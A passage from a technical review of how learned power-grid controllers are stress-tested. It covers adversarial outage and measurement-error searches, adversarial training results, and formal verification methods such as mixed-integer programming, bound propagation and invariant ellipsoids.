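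The method also covers only a single switching decision. A full day in five-minute steps would need 288 linked copies of the controller and the power-flow equations. Even for one moment, the number of possible outages grows quickly with the number of lines lost. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) discusses the related problem of finding the line outages that cause the most load shedding. It cites a study that screened out all but 0.14% of the four-line combinations on the 118-bus grid and still kept the worst case. The grid has 186 branches, so about 68,000 of the 48 million combinations would remain.

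### Searching on a learned simulator

Some researchers train neural networks to approximate the power flow, because they are fast and supply gradients. A search that uses such a network will exploit the network's errors as well as the controller's weaknesses.

Parker measured how large such errors can become on the 14-bus grid. The simulator was a graph neural network, which passes information along the lines of the grid. It had about 7.5 million parameters and was trained on 48,600 solved power flows. Parker wrote the neural network and the AC equations as constraints and maximised the difference between their results. For each bus, Parker searched once for the largest overestimate and once for the largest underestimate.

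The errors reached 3.4 per unit in reactive power and 0.08 per unit in voltage. The feeder's upper and lower voltage limits are both within 0.08 per unit of nominal. The neural network's voltage errors were systematically larger when it overestimated the voltage, so a search on this simulator could easily miss low-voltage failures.

The AC equations can have more than one solution, so a large difference does not by itself prove that the neural network was wrong. Parker therefore also measured how badly the network's answers violated the power balance. The average error was 0.3 at the points the searches found and 0.04 on the training data.

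Other results point to the same weakness. *SafePowerGraph*, a benchmark for graph neural networks on power grids, reports that changes in energy prices raised errors in one reactive-power output by up to five orders of magnitude. Training data can also omit the most stressed conditions. *Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (2026) describes a learned simulator whose developers discarded every scenario in which the power flow failed to converge. These scenarios made up 26% of attempts and occurred mostly at high load, which a search for failures is likely to explore.

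A tester can use a learned simulator to propose scenarios, but has to rerun each apparent failure with the full AC equations to remove false alarms. The tester also has to rerun a random selection of scenarios that looked safe to estimate how many failures the learned simulator misses.

### The 2021 search for worst-case outages

Earlier work shows how a search can make a grid look safer than it is. Donti and colleagues wanted a generation schedule, or dispatch, that would survive up to three simultaneous outages on a grid with 4,622 nodes. The grid has 6,133 components that could fail, which gives over 38 billion combinations of three. They alternated between using a gradient search to find the most damaging outages and adjusting the dispatch.

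Gradients need continuous variables, so Donti and colleagues allowed partial outages, such as a line that has lost 40% of its ability to conduct current. Together, the partial outages could add up to at most three full outages. The amount of computation in each step did not depend on this limit, and the whole calculation took 21 minutes on a laptop. On a 14-node grid, the search found damaging outages in about a minute, but it returned a mixture of partial outages on several lines. The tester would have to round such a result to real outages and simulate it again before counting it as a failure.

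Donti and colleagues checked the dispatch for the large grid on 428,730 randomly chosen triple outages and counted 1,122 violations, compared with 4,086 for an ordinary dispatch that ignores outages. If each violation belongs to a different triple outage, this rate suggests that about 100 million of the 38 billion triple outages would still cause one. Some violations are unavoidable, because three outages can cut off part of the grid completely.

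Dawson and Fan (2023), in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help*, tested an alternating search of this kind on grids with 14 and 57 buses. The search kept ten sets of outages and ended with a dispatch that withstood all of them. They then tested the dispatch against a million random sets of outages. On the 14-bus grid, 17.7% of these were worse than the worst of the ten and violated voltage or power limits. Ten random draws would have had an 86% chance of including at least one such set.

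Dawson and Fan give two explanations. A gradient search stops at the nearest local maximum, and the dispatch had adapted to the ten sets of outages the search had found. A frozen controller can't adapt during a test, but it may already have adapted in the same way if the developer trained it against the same search the tester uses.

Their remedy adds random noise to the gradient steps and accepts or rejects each step so that, in the long run, the search visits a set of outages y in proportion to

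p₀(y) · e^S(y)

Here p₀ is the prior probability of the outages and S is their severity, which combines cost with limit violations. The noise lets the search leave a local maximum, and p₀ steers it away from very unlikely combinations. None of the million random draws in the new test was worse than the worst case the search found. The resulting dispatch cost more on average. The evidence comes only from the two small grids.

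### What a found failure proves and a failed search does not

A failure found by a search is conclusive within the simulator, because anyone with the same controller, simulator and scenario can repeat the run and get the same positive score. This holds whether the scenario came from a gradient, an adversary or a lucky guess. One such run refutes the claim that no permitted change causes a violation, but it doesn't show how often such changes occur or whether the simulator is accurate.

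The tester still has to check that the scenario lies inside the perturbation set and that the score does not come from a numerical error. If the power flow fails to converge, the solver may have failed for technical reasons, or the grid may have no valid operating state. A tester should report such runs separately and try to solve them again with different settings. Chevalier and colleagues rejected and redrew random scenarios that they could not solve. This happened on the 118-bus grid when the largest networks switched off many lines, and they attribute it to the way they modelled the grid. But if some of those scenarios were real failures, the random baseline was too low.

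A search that finds no failure proves nothing about the scenarios it did not simulate. The gradient search on the feeder found no violation from one starting point, where it returned −0.02, but found one from another. Only complete verification, which covers the whole perturbation set, can rule out a failure.

Restarts make a null result more informative. If 59 searches from independent random starting points all end without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of starting points would lead this search to one. The calculation is the same as for 59 runs without a failure in a statistical certificate. The result depends on the search method as much as on the controller, because a method that stops on every plateau would also find no failures.

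Random sampling provides a baseline that does not depend on how well the search works. If 299 points drawn uniformly from the perturbation set all pass, then with 95% confidence less than 1% of the set's volume contains failures. But with six parameters, failures could fill a block that spans 46% of every parameter's range and still take up less than 1% of the volume.

Using several search methods helps because they get stuck for different reasons. An evolution strategy can leave a plateau that stops a gradient search, while a gradient search can follow a narrow ridge that random draws would rarely hit. If different methods reach nearly the same highest score from many starting points, a much worse scenario is less likely to remain undiscovered. However, if the methods use the same simulator, its errors affect all of their results.

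The tester should report the highest score even when it is negative. A highest score of −0.02 means the voltage came within 0.001 per unit of its limit, so a slightly larger perturbation set might contain a failure. A score of −0.5 means a wider margin. The tester can also run the same search, with the same number of runs, on an older version of the controller known to fail. If the search misses the known failure, finding no failure in the new version is weak evidence that it is safe.

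## What stress tests of learned grid controllers have found

Researchers have tested learned grid controllers with false measurements and power line outages, and a related study varied device settings and load together on a microgrid. In several of these tests, the controller failed under changes chosen by a search, even though random changes within the same limits did limited harm. Most of the tests ran in Grid2Op, where the usual measure is the number of five-minute steps before a blackout.

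### False measurements

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) used an early observation attack to test two learned voltage controllers, trained with the PPO and A2C algorithms, and a conventional model-predictive controller for comparison. The model-predictive controller repeatedly optimises its next actions with a simplified model of the grid. The attack could change the measurements by 5% overall but not the grid itself. The reward penalises energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives averages over 200 samples on a 39-bus grid.

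| Controller | Correct measurements | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-predictive | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |

A2C did as well as the model-predictive controller when measurements were correct, but its reward fell more than six times as far under deliberately chosen measurement errors. PPO's results varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 12.5 under chosen errors, so its better score under random errors is probably due to chance.

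Chen and colleagues also attacked the measurements of a controller that switches lines and rearranges substations, and its average reward fell by 79%. But even with correct measurements, this controller lasted only 18 steps on average, or an hour and a half, so the result is weak evidence of how such attacks affect competent controllers.

A more recent observation attack comes from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose a set of measures and apply them to the "curriculum agent", a public Grid2Op controller for the 14-bus grid. Three programs, which they call perturbation agents, alter the controller's readings of generation, load and line flows:

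- The random agent imitates faulty metering. With a set probability at each step, it picks one reading and either replaces it with zero or multiplies it by a random factor, for half an hour on average.

- The gradient agent can change every reading at every step by up to 10%, in the direction that makes the controller's best action look less attractive.

- The learned agent uses reinforcement learning to decide when and how to interfere. It can shift readings by up to 10%, or replace a few of them with zero or a very large number.

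In this framework, robustness means maintaining performance while the readings are wrong. Tjhay and colleagues measure it by total reward, steps survived, reward per action and the number of actions that change. They also use a similarity score to check whether the new action affects the same substations and connections as the original one. Resilience means recovering from a disturbance, and its measures include how long performance keeps falling, how long it takes to recover, and the area between the reward curves with and without the disturbance.

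Over 35 runs of up to four weeks, the controller kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time under the gradient agent. It also did so under the random agent, except when that agent added a new error at every step. Under the learned agent, it kept less than 30%. The learned agent changed 53 of every 1,000 actions, and the gradient agent changed fewer than two. But only the learned agent could choose when to insert a zero or a very large number, so the comparison does not separate the effect of good timing from that of larger errors.

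The resilience results are harder to interpret. At a 40% error probability, the area between the reward curves, per 1,000 steps, was 109 under the learned agent and 146 under the random agent, although the learned agent did far more damage. This is possibly because a figure per 1,000 steps leaves out most of the harm from an early blackout. Recovery time is clearer. The grid took 1,057 steps (almost four days) to return toward its undisturbed state under the learned agent and roughly a day under the random one. Tjhay and colleagues do not specify what values a controller should reach to be certified.

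An attack can change almost all of a battery controller's decisions without doing much harm. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) also used observation attacks, on controllers for one building's battery in CityLearn. With correct measurements, a PPO controller that chooses among 20 fixed charging and discharging levels cut the building's electricity consumption to 88% of what it was without a learned controller. Attacks meant to cause any wrong action changed about 99% of the controller's decisions but raised consumption only to 91% or 93% of that baseline, because a slightly different charging level makes little difference.

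When the attack aimed for the most harmful action at every step, consumption rose to 3.27, but this required much larger errors, with the temperature reading off by several degrees each time. A less extreme attack changed inputs by up to 5% of their range and tried to swap charging and discharging. It raised consumption to 0.96 for the PPO controller and to 1.24 for a controller trained with the SAC algorithm, which can output any value in a continuous range. At 1.24, the building used more electricity than it would have without the controller.

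These figures measure energy use, not whether limits were violated. CityLearn doesn't model the wider grid, so the test can't show whether many batteries with misled controllers would overload a transformer.

### Lost power lines

Disconnecting a line is a sample-space attack, because the line's power actually shifts to other lines and the controller receives correct measurements of the result. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* describes such a test, which RTE built into a 2020 competition. The opponent in this test follows a random rule instead of a trained network. Once in every 24-hour period, it disconnects one of ten lines for four hours, favoring lines that carry more than their usual load.

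RTE's researchers took three controllers from this competition and one from an earlier competition that had no opponent, and ran all four under both sets of conditions. A controller that does nothing scores 0, and one that completes a scenario scores at least 80.

| Controller | Competition it came from | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | With opponent | 71.2 | 61.1 |
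| binbinchen | With opponent | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | With opponent | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | Without opponent | 58.2 | 19.1 |

One outage a day cost zenghsh3 two thirds of its score. The other three lost between 14% and 39%.

A controller can score highly by clearing overloads after a line is lost, so a high score does not establish N-1 security. The researchers therefore tested N-1 security separately on 24 one-week scenarios. At every step, they simulated losing each of the ten lines and checked for overloads before the controller could respond. The rl_agnet controller again did best, but binbinchen did about as well as a simple baseline that had scored only 10.8 with the opponent. The researchers suspect that binbinchen relies on correcting overloads rather than preventing them.

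Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, replaced the random rule with an adversary that learned which lines to disconnect and when. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines and had to wait 50 steps, or about four hours, between disconnections. The researchers excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The agents they attacked included two 2020 competition winners, KAIST and PARL. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout in ten scenarios of up to 864 steps (three days). Each column uses a different grid, so only figures within a column can be compared.

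| Outages | KAIST, 14-bus grid | KAIST, part of 118-bus grid | PARL, part of 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random line | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 322 | 44 | 155 |
| Learned adversary | 160 | 35 | 7 |

On the larger grid, random outages were enough to defeat the KAIST agent, and the learned adversary was only slightly more effective. The PARL agent lasted longer against random outages, and it had won the competition with RTE's opponent, which similarly favours loaded lines. Yet the learned adversary brought down its grid in little more than half an hour. In most runs, the adversary needed just one disconnection. A controller that copes fairly well with random outages can therefore still have a severe weakness that only a search reveals.

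The adversary also worked on controllers it had not trained against. An adversary trained on the KAIST agent cut the survival of another competition entry, the NANYANG agent, from 451 steps to 98, while one trained on the NANYANG agent itself cut it only to 186. Pan, Lee and colleagues conclude that the adversary learns which lines are critical to the grid, not just the quirks of one controller. But training on a weak baseline controller produced a less effective adversary, which left the KAIST agent with 444 of its normal 790 steps.

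Without outages, the KAIST agent survived far longer than the NANYANG agent, but in these transfer tests it lost a larger share of its survival time under each of the three adversaries. Selecting a controller by its normal performance could therefore favor the more fragile one.

Many tests from 2025 and 2026 still use simple opponents. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), for example, uses an opponent that disconnects lines chosen at random from a fixed list and waits between disconnections. Each line returns to service automatically. Even opponents of this general type can defeat standard controllers. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, reports on 12 variants of a PPO controller that faced an opponent on the 14-bus grid. None completed a scenario, and each survived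 only about 5% of the steps, or a day and a third out of four weeks. Fewer than 0.8% of steps had an overload, so a test that counted only overloaded steps would have made these controllers look safe.

Without an opponent, Dogoulis and Cordy's PPO controller survived 83% of a one-week scenario on a 14-bus grid. The two studies trained their controllers differently, so the difference in survival only roughly indicates the opponent's effect.

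Dogoulis and Cordy also ran a harder sample-space test in 2026. They used a version of the 118-bus grid with a large share of wind and solar power, where the opponent can disconnect up to three lines at once, at most one in each of three areas. Over five one-week scenarios of 2,017 steps, plain PPO kept the grid running for 113 steps on average and their own controller for 435. A specialised controller adapted from the winner of a 2023 competition did best, at 718 steps, or about two and a half days. They did not run this grid without the opponent, so some of the difficulty may come from its size, maintenance outages and variable renewable output. Losing three lines at once is also more than N-1 security requires a grid to withstand.

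### Inverter settings and demand changed together

*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* shows why testing one kind of change at a time can miss a failure, although it tests a data-centre microgrid rather than a learned controller. Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI data centre with solar panels, a battery and a grid connection. They changed the solar inverters' settings and the data centre's demand within fixed bounds. Both changes affect the microgrid itself, so this is a sample-space attack.

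They judged stability by the eigenvalues of the system's equations. If the largest real part among the eigenvalues is negative, every small disturbance fades, and if it is positive, at least one grows.

At the tested operating point, neither the worst inverter settings nor the worst demand alone made the microgrid unstable. The largest real part of its eigenvalues was −0.34 with the worst settings and −1.32 with the worst demand. With both, it was +0.73, and the microgrid was unstable. In a time simulation of a combined case, the inverter frequency swung by more than 20% of its nominal value.

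Lower load and lost reactive capability combined in the same way in the feeder example. The microgrid study does not show whether a learned controller would have damped the oscillation or made it worse.

### What adversarial training achieved

Adversarial training exposes a controller to harmful changes while it is learning. Pan, Lee and colleagues trained the KAIST agent for 100 rounds without outages and then another 100 against a fixed source of outages. They found that starting from an untrained network made the training difficult. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 864, on the part of the 118-bus grid used above, with training methods in rows and tests in columns.

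| Outages in training | No outages | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned adversary | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned adversary increased survival under its attacks from about 4 hours to 28, but the grid still blacked out on the second day on average. This training also helped against random outages, which the adversary had not caused in training. Training on random outages did not help against the learned adversary, and the small drop in survival, from 46 steps to 24, could be due to chance.

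Training against the learned adversary also improved normal performance, and the resulting controller had no blackouts in the ten scenarios without outages. Longer training alone probably does not explain the improvement, because the controllers trained on random outages had the same number of extra rounds and improved much less. But with only ten scenarios, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 26% at 95% confidence.

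The 333-step figure probably overstates the controller's robustness, because Pan, Lee and colleagues tested the retrained controller against the same adversary used to retrain it. They report no test with a new adversary trained to defeat it. Dawson and Fan's dispatch experiments showed that a solution can adapt to the outages a search has found and still fail on others. All the attacks also targeted the same small set of lines, and the experiment provides no evidence about changes in load, renewable output, device behaviour or measurements.

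RTE's competition results also support adversarial training. The three controllers developed for the competition with outages scored higher than zenghsh3 even without the opponent, so preparing for outages did not visibly reduce their normal performance. However, the researchers caution that they had only one strong controller from the other competition. Different teams built the four controllers, so design differences could explain part of the gap.

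*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) compares controllers trained with and without an opponent, with five training runs for each design. With the opponent, training rewards were lower but varied less between runs. The researchers interpret the smaller variation as a sign of more robust policies, but an opponent that ends most scenarios early would also narrow the range of possible rewards. The lower training rewards don't measure how much worse the controllers would perform in normal operation, because the opponent made the training conditions harder.

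On the battery task, adversarial training made the controller more robust to attacks but worse in normal operation. Broda-Milian and colleagues used a method called ATLA, which alternates between training a controller and training an adversary that alters its observations. The resulting controller was almost immune to its training adversary and lost less performance than the ordinary controller under every other attack they compared. But it consumed more electricity in normal operation, which cancelled out the benefit, and under some attacks it still consumed more than the ordinary controller. It did better on demand peaks and sudden changes in demand while under attack, but worse on both in normal operation. The researchers do not recommend ATLA for this task in general, although they think it could suit a large storage facility whose consumption matters to the grid.

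The large errors used in training may have contributed to this cost. The attack that tried to reverse charging used errors of up to 5%, while the ATLA adversary used in training could shift the electricity price reading by 52% of its range and the load reading by 37%. A controller trained to handle errors that large has to give up some of the savings that accurate readings make possible.

Limiting the controller to fixed charging levels, a simpler design choice, gave some robustness without a loss in normal performance. With errors of at most 3%, electricity consumption rose by 0.025 for this controller and by 0.104 for a PPO controller with continuous output. The advantage was much smaller for sudden changes in demand, which rose by 0.142 and 0.156 respectively. One weakness of the comparison is that the continuous controller needed a different reward and 80 times as many training episodes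 to reach similar electricity consumption.

Developers also have to decide which attack to train against. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) trains separate voltage controllers on a 123-bus feeder against the two observation attacks mentioned earlier. One attack takes a single gradient step and pushes more than 92% of the altered voltage readings to the maximum permitted error. It lowered the reward more, but the other attack, which takes several smaller steps, caused more voltage violations. Lost reward is therefore a poor guide to this choice too. Because both attacks alter only voltage readings, a controller that is robust to both may still not be robust to a real change in load.

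Whatever it achieves, adversarial training produces a new controller, and any certificate for the old one no longer applies.

### Are the tested changes too unlikely to matter?

N-1 security requires the grid to withstand any single failure, however improbable, so the loss of a single line is a fair test even though a grid operator could object that many of these tests use events too rare to affect a real grid. Random outages can also expose the problem without a search. Random single-line outages cut the KAIST agent's survival on the larger grid from 738 steps to 55.

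The tests exaggerate how often lines fail. RTE's opponent causes an outage every day, and the adversary that Pan, Lee and colleagues trained can cause almost six a day, so survival times under these opponents don't predict how long a real grid would last. But because the learned adversary usually needed only one disconnection to cause a blackout, less frequent outages would mostly delay blackouts, not prevent them.

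Even rare line outages can cause blackouts more often than a strict safety target allows. Suppose a controller fails to prevent a blackout whenever one of ten critical lines fails, and each line fails once in ten years on average. The grid would then black out about once a year, or on 0.27% of days. A certificate with a bound of 0.30% per day would allow this rate. If the certificate's scenarios include no line outages, its bound doesn't cover these blackouts.

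Combined failures can also be more likely than they look, because several faults can share one cause, as they did in Virginia in 2024.

The objection is stronger for observation attacks. Ordinary meter errors rarely all point in the direction that harms a controller most. In the 39-bus test by Chen and colleagues, random errors lowered the A2C controller's reward by 0.80, while errors of the same size chosen to harm it lowered the reward by 6.79. The worst case matters if someone tampers with the readings, or if a shared fault such as a wrong calibration shifts many readings at once. The several-degree temperature errors in the strongest CityLearn attack would need a cause of this kind.

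Yu and colleagues estimated how often the combined change could destabilise the microgrid. They checked every minute of five simulated days, allowing for uncertainty in solar output and in the data centre's response. In 66% of the minutes, the change could cause instability under at least one of the conditions considered. In only 0.6% of the minutes, it could do so under conditions that made up at least 90% of the probability weight. Both figures apply only if the inverter settings and the demand have already been changed, and Yu and colleagues give no probability for that.

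## Proofs that cover every perturbation in a set

The highest safety score that a search finds is only a lower bound on the worst score in the perturbation set. A verifier computes an upper bound on that worst score. If the upper bound is negative, the tester has a guarantee that no permitted change causes a violation.

Verifiers usually have to simplify the problem to solve it, so the worst-case value they report tends to be higher than the true one. If a search returns −0.02 and the verifier returns 0.04, the question stays undecided. A "complete" verifier will settle it given unlimited computing time, while an "incomplete" one is faster but may never settle it. Both kinds need the controller's weights and the grid's equations, so neither works on a vendor's sealed controller.

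### One neuron as a mixed-integer programme

Most neural networks are built from ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum ẑ of its inputs and outputs z = max(ẑ, 0). The feeder controller from the midday example can be written as a single ReLU neuron. If the feeder exports power P, the controller asks the inverters to absorb

z = max(ẑ, 0), where ẑ = (0.04·P − 0.029) / 0.03

The far-end voltage is 1.02 + 0.04·P − 0.03·z, so the controller lowers any voltage above 1.049 per unit to that value. Suppose larger inverters can absorb up to 0.27 instead of 0.1, and the tester wants to prove that the voltage stays below 1.05 for every load within 10% of its sampled value. P then lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and ẑ between −0.033 and 0.233.

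A linear solver can't handle the kink in the maximum. The tester therefore adds a binary variable r, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, and replaces the neuron with four inequalities:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z ≤ ẑ + 0.033·(1 − r)

z ≤ 0.233·r

If r is 1, the inequalities force z to equal ẑ. If r is 0, they force z to be 0 and require ẑ to be zero or negative. They reproduce the neuron exactly, so the solver can maximise the voltage over P, z and r. The two values of r give two cases, which together cover the infinitely many possible loads. With r = 1, the voltage is 1.049 for every possible P. With r = 0, P is at most 0.725 and the voltage cannot exceed 1.049.

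With the original inverters, the absorbed power is min(z, 0.1), which equals z − max(z − 0.1, 0) and so needs one more neuron. The solver then returns a counterexample in which the voltage reaches 1.053 at a load of 0.9.

A larger network needs one binary variable per neuron, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The solver avoids trying them all by discarding whole groups of patterns that cannot contain the worst case. It discards more patterns when the range for each ẑ is tight, so testers first compute these ranges layer by layer from the limits on the inputs.

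*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) introduced what it calls the first framework for this kind of verification in power systems. It verified neural networks that classify operating points as safe or unsafe under N-1 security. One test looked for the highest wind power that two classifiers for a 9-bus grid would accept as safe. The true limit was 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity, but the solver found points at 97% and 99% that the classifiers accepted. Those points combined high wind with almost no load, so one generator would have had to absorb the surplus. Adding the power balance as a constraint lowered the figures to 90% and 89%.

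The size of the neural network was already a problem for the solver. On a classifier for a 162-bus grid, with four layers of 100 neurons, the solver had found no answer after 50 minutes. After the researchers set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the network, the solver took 22 seconds, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

Such a proof shows that the classifier gives every point in a region the same label, but that label may be wrong.

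### Bound propagation with branch and bound

A faster method replaces each neuron with straight lines above and below its output. For the feeder's neuron, z lies on or above the line α·ẑ for any slope α between 0 and 1. Only this lower line matters here, because the voltage is highest when the inverters absorb least.

With α = 0, the verifier allows for the inverters absorbing nothing. Its upper bound on the voltage is 1.02 + 0.04 × 0.9 = 1.056, which is above the limit, so the result is undecided. With α = 1, the bound is 1.049, which proves that the feeder is safe. In a full network, the verifier carries such lines backwards from the output to the inputs until one linear function of the inputs bounds the output. A single formula then gives the extreme value of that function over a box of inputs.

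The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts these slopes, the α in its name, to tighten the bound. If the result is still undecided, the verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where ẑ is positive and one where it is negative. The neuron is exactly linear in each case. The verifier uses multipliers called β to include the restriction on ẑ in the bound. For the feeder, one split gives 1.049 in both cases even with α = 0. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time. Graphics processors can handle many branches at once.

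Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, applied alpha-beta-CROWN to a 500-bus model of the South Carolina grid. Their neural network predicts whether the generators will stay in step with each other after a fault, which normally requires a slow simulation. They took 1,000 random operating points and let every generator's output and every load vary by up to 5%. A quick gradient search found variations that changed the prediction for 63.4% of the points. Propagated bounds proved that the prediction could not change for another 29.7%, and splitting settled a further 6.5%. The remaining 0.4% were undecided. Each check took 0.2 seconds on average.

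Su and Zhao then used the verifier to choose a generation schedule. Full simulations of random samples around the cheapest schedule had revealed two unstable cases. They raised the required stability margin until the verifier returned a proof. The new schedule moved 25.5 megawatts from one generator to another and cost $19,058 instead of $19,036.

The proof covers the neural network that predicts stability, not the simulated grid. That network misclassified almost 1% of its test cases. The schedule's stability index rose by 2.0 points, hardly more than the average error of 1.86 points in the network that estimates it. A tester would still need to run full simulations of the new schedule.

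Standard verifiers also have no way to include equations such as the power balance, because they were designed for networks whose inputs vary freely. In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) moved linear grid constraints into the quantity that the verifier bounds, with a multiplier for each constraint. They also combined hundreds of separate limits into one value for the worst violation by chaining minimum functions like the one in the feeder example. For neural networks that predict generation schedules, they report speedups that can exceed a factor of 100 over a commercial mixed-integer solver.

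### An ellipsoid that the state cannot leave

Verifying one decision does not show that the grid remains safe after thousands of them. A proof can cover an unlimited period by using an invariant set, which is a region of states that the grid never leaves if it starts inside, under any permitted disturbance.

For a single inverter, the region can be an interval. Suppose the inverter's reactive power q moves toward a requested value K at the rate K − q, and K stays between −2,000 and 2,000 volt-amperes reactive (VAr). The rate is zero or negative at q = 2,000, so q can't rise above that value, and it is zero or positive at q = −2,000, so q can't fall below that one. The tester only needs to check the two ends of the interval and doesn't have to simulate the inverter over time.

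With several inverters, the region is usually an ellipsoid, the set of all q with qᵀPq ≤ 1 for some matrix P. The October 2026 paper *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* finds such an ellipsoid for a feeder on which both the voltage readings and the inverters' reactive power may be corrupted. The controllers are not learned. Each inverter follows a fixed "droop" curve that sets its reactive power according to its own voltage reading. The proof makes four assumptions:

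1. The droop curve passes through zero, never slopes the wrong way, and has a maximum slope and a maximum output.

2. Each customer's net active power and reactive consumption stay within stated bounds.

3. The voltage at the head of the feeder stays within a stated distance of nominal.

4. The errors in the readings and the reactive power satisfy a quadratic inequality, which may depend on the inverters' current state.

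The ellipsoid must then meet three conditions for every permitted disturbance and attack. On its boundary, qᵀPq must never increase. Everywhere inside it, the corrupted reactive power must stay within each inverter's capacity, and every customer's voltage must stay within its limits.

To check infinitely many cases at once, the method represents each assumption as a quadratic function that is zero or negative whenever the assumption holds. It then searches for non-negative multipliers such that, for example, the rate of change of qᵀPq never exceeds the weighted sum of these functions. If such multipliers exist, the rate cannot be positive while the assumptions hold. This condition is a linear matrix inequality, meaning that a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must have no positive eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so solvers handle them reliably. The researchers had to fix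 one number in advance and found a suitable value by trying a grid of candidates.

The test feeder has five customers and is based on a CIGRE benchmark. Its nominal voltage is 230 volts, with limits 5% above and below that. The voltage at the head of the feeder may vary by 5 volts, and each inverter can supply or absorb between 1,990 and 3,464 VAr.

The certificate covers an attack that is large in some respects. The attack removes half of the reactive power each controller requests and shifts each voltage reading in proportion to that request. A further error can reach 70% of an inverter's reactive capacity, or about 2 volts on a reading, but only if it affects a single inverter or reading. If the error is spread evenly over all five inverters, the limit is 31% of capacity each. The same calculation covers an inverter that delivers half its requested reactive power because of a fault.

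The solver found a certificate, and in a 20-second simulation of one such attack every voltage stayed between 218.5 and 241.5 volts. But the stated bounds are so mild that, by the paper's voltage formula, the voltages would stay between about 223 and 237 volts if the inverters supplied no reactive power. The certificate therefore shows that corrupted inverters can't push this feeder outside its limits, but not that the controllers could correct an otherwise unsafe voltage.

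The proof relies on the shape of the droop curve, not on how it was obtained, so it would also apply to a small neural network that reads only the local voltage and meets the first assumption. A controller that combines readings from the whole feeder would need a different proof.

### Training a controller that a verifier can certify

If no certificate exists for a finished controller, the developer can change the controller. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a neural network controller together with a storage function V, which resembles an energy. The states with V below some level ρ form the invariant region.

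Each round of training draws random states and disturbances and penalises those that violate the conditions for a certificate. Random draws may miss violations confined to a very small part of the region, so a gradient search also looks for the worst violations and stores them for reuse. Another penalty favours a larger region. When the search has found no violations for several rounds, simulations show how far the training area can expand. After training, alpha-beta-CROWN searches for the largest ρ at which it can prove the conditions for every state in the region.

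The final proof does not depend on which counterexamples the training found, so it holds even if the controller has adapted to them.

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum with limited torque, not on a grid. The table gives the certified area in terms of the pendulum's angle and speed. One experiment applied a bounded disturbance to the torque, and the other allowed the torque to differ from the commanded value by up to 25%.

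| Method | Area with bounded disturbance | Minutes | Area with uncertain torque | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Storage function trained | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Controller and storage function trained | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The largest certified region is 78 times the size of the matrix-inequality baseline in the first experiment and 10 times in the second. Most of the gain came from the verifier. Before any training, switching to alpha-beta-CROWN enlarged the region by a factor of 51 for the same controller and storage function, and training both added a further factor of 1.5. The matrix inequality certifies a smaller region because it replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation and the torque limit with wide quadratic envelopes, which allow behaviour that the pendulum cannot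 show.

The search and the proof also gave slightly different results after training. In the first experiment, the gradient search found no violation in a region of size 13.1, but the verifier could certify only 12.5, leaving a gap of 0.6 that may be safe but is unproven.

### Squeezing the smallest harmful load change

Upper and lower bounds can also determine the smallest change in load that no generation schedule can handle, which is the quantity Chevalier and Wheeler calculate.

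A town uses 100 megawatts. A line supplies 90 and can carry 100, and a local generator supplies 10 and can produce 30. If the line takes all of any increase in demand, the town can add 10 megawatts. If the line and generator share the increase equally, the line reaches its limit after an increase of 20. If the generator takes two thirds, both reach their limits at an increase of 30, which proves that every increase up to 30 is manageable. Any larger increase exceeds their combined capacity of 130, so 30 is the exact limit.

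On a real network, Chevalier and Wheeler look for the best rule that makes each generator's response a linear function of the changes in load. For every limit in the grid, a formula gives the smallest load change that would reach that limit under the rule, and the smallest of these values is a guaranteed lower bound. Operators would not have to use the rule, because it only proves that a workable schedule exists.

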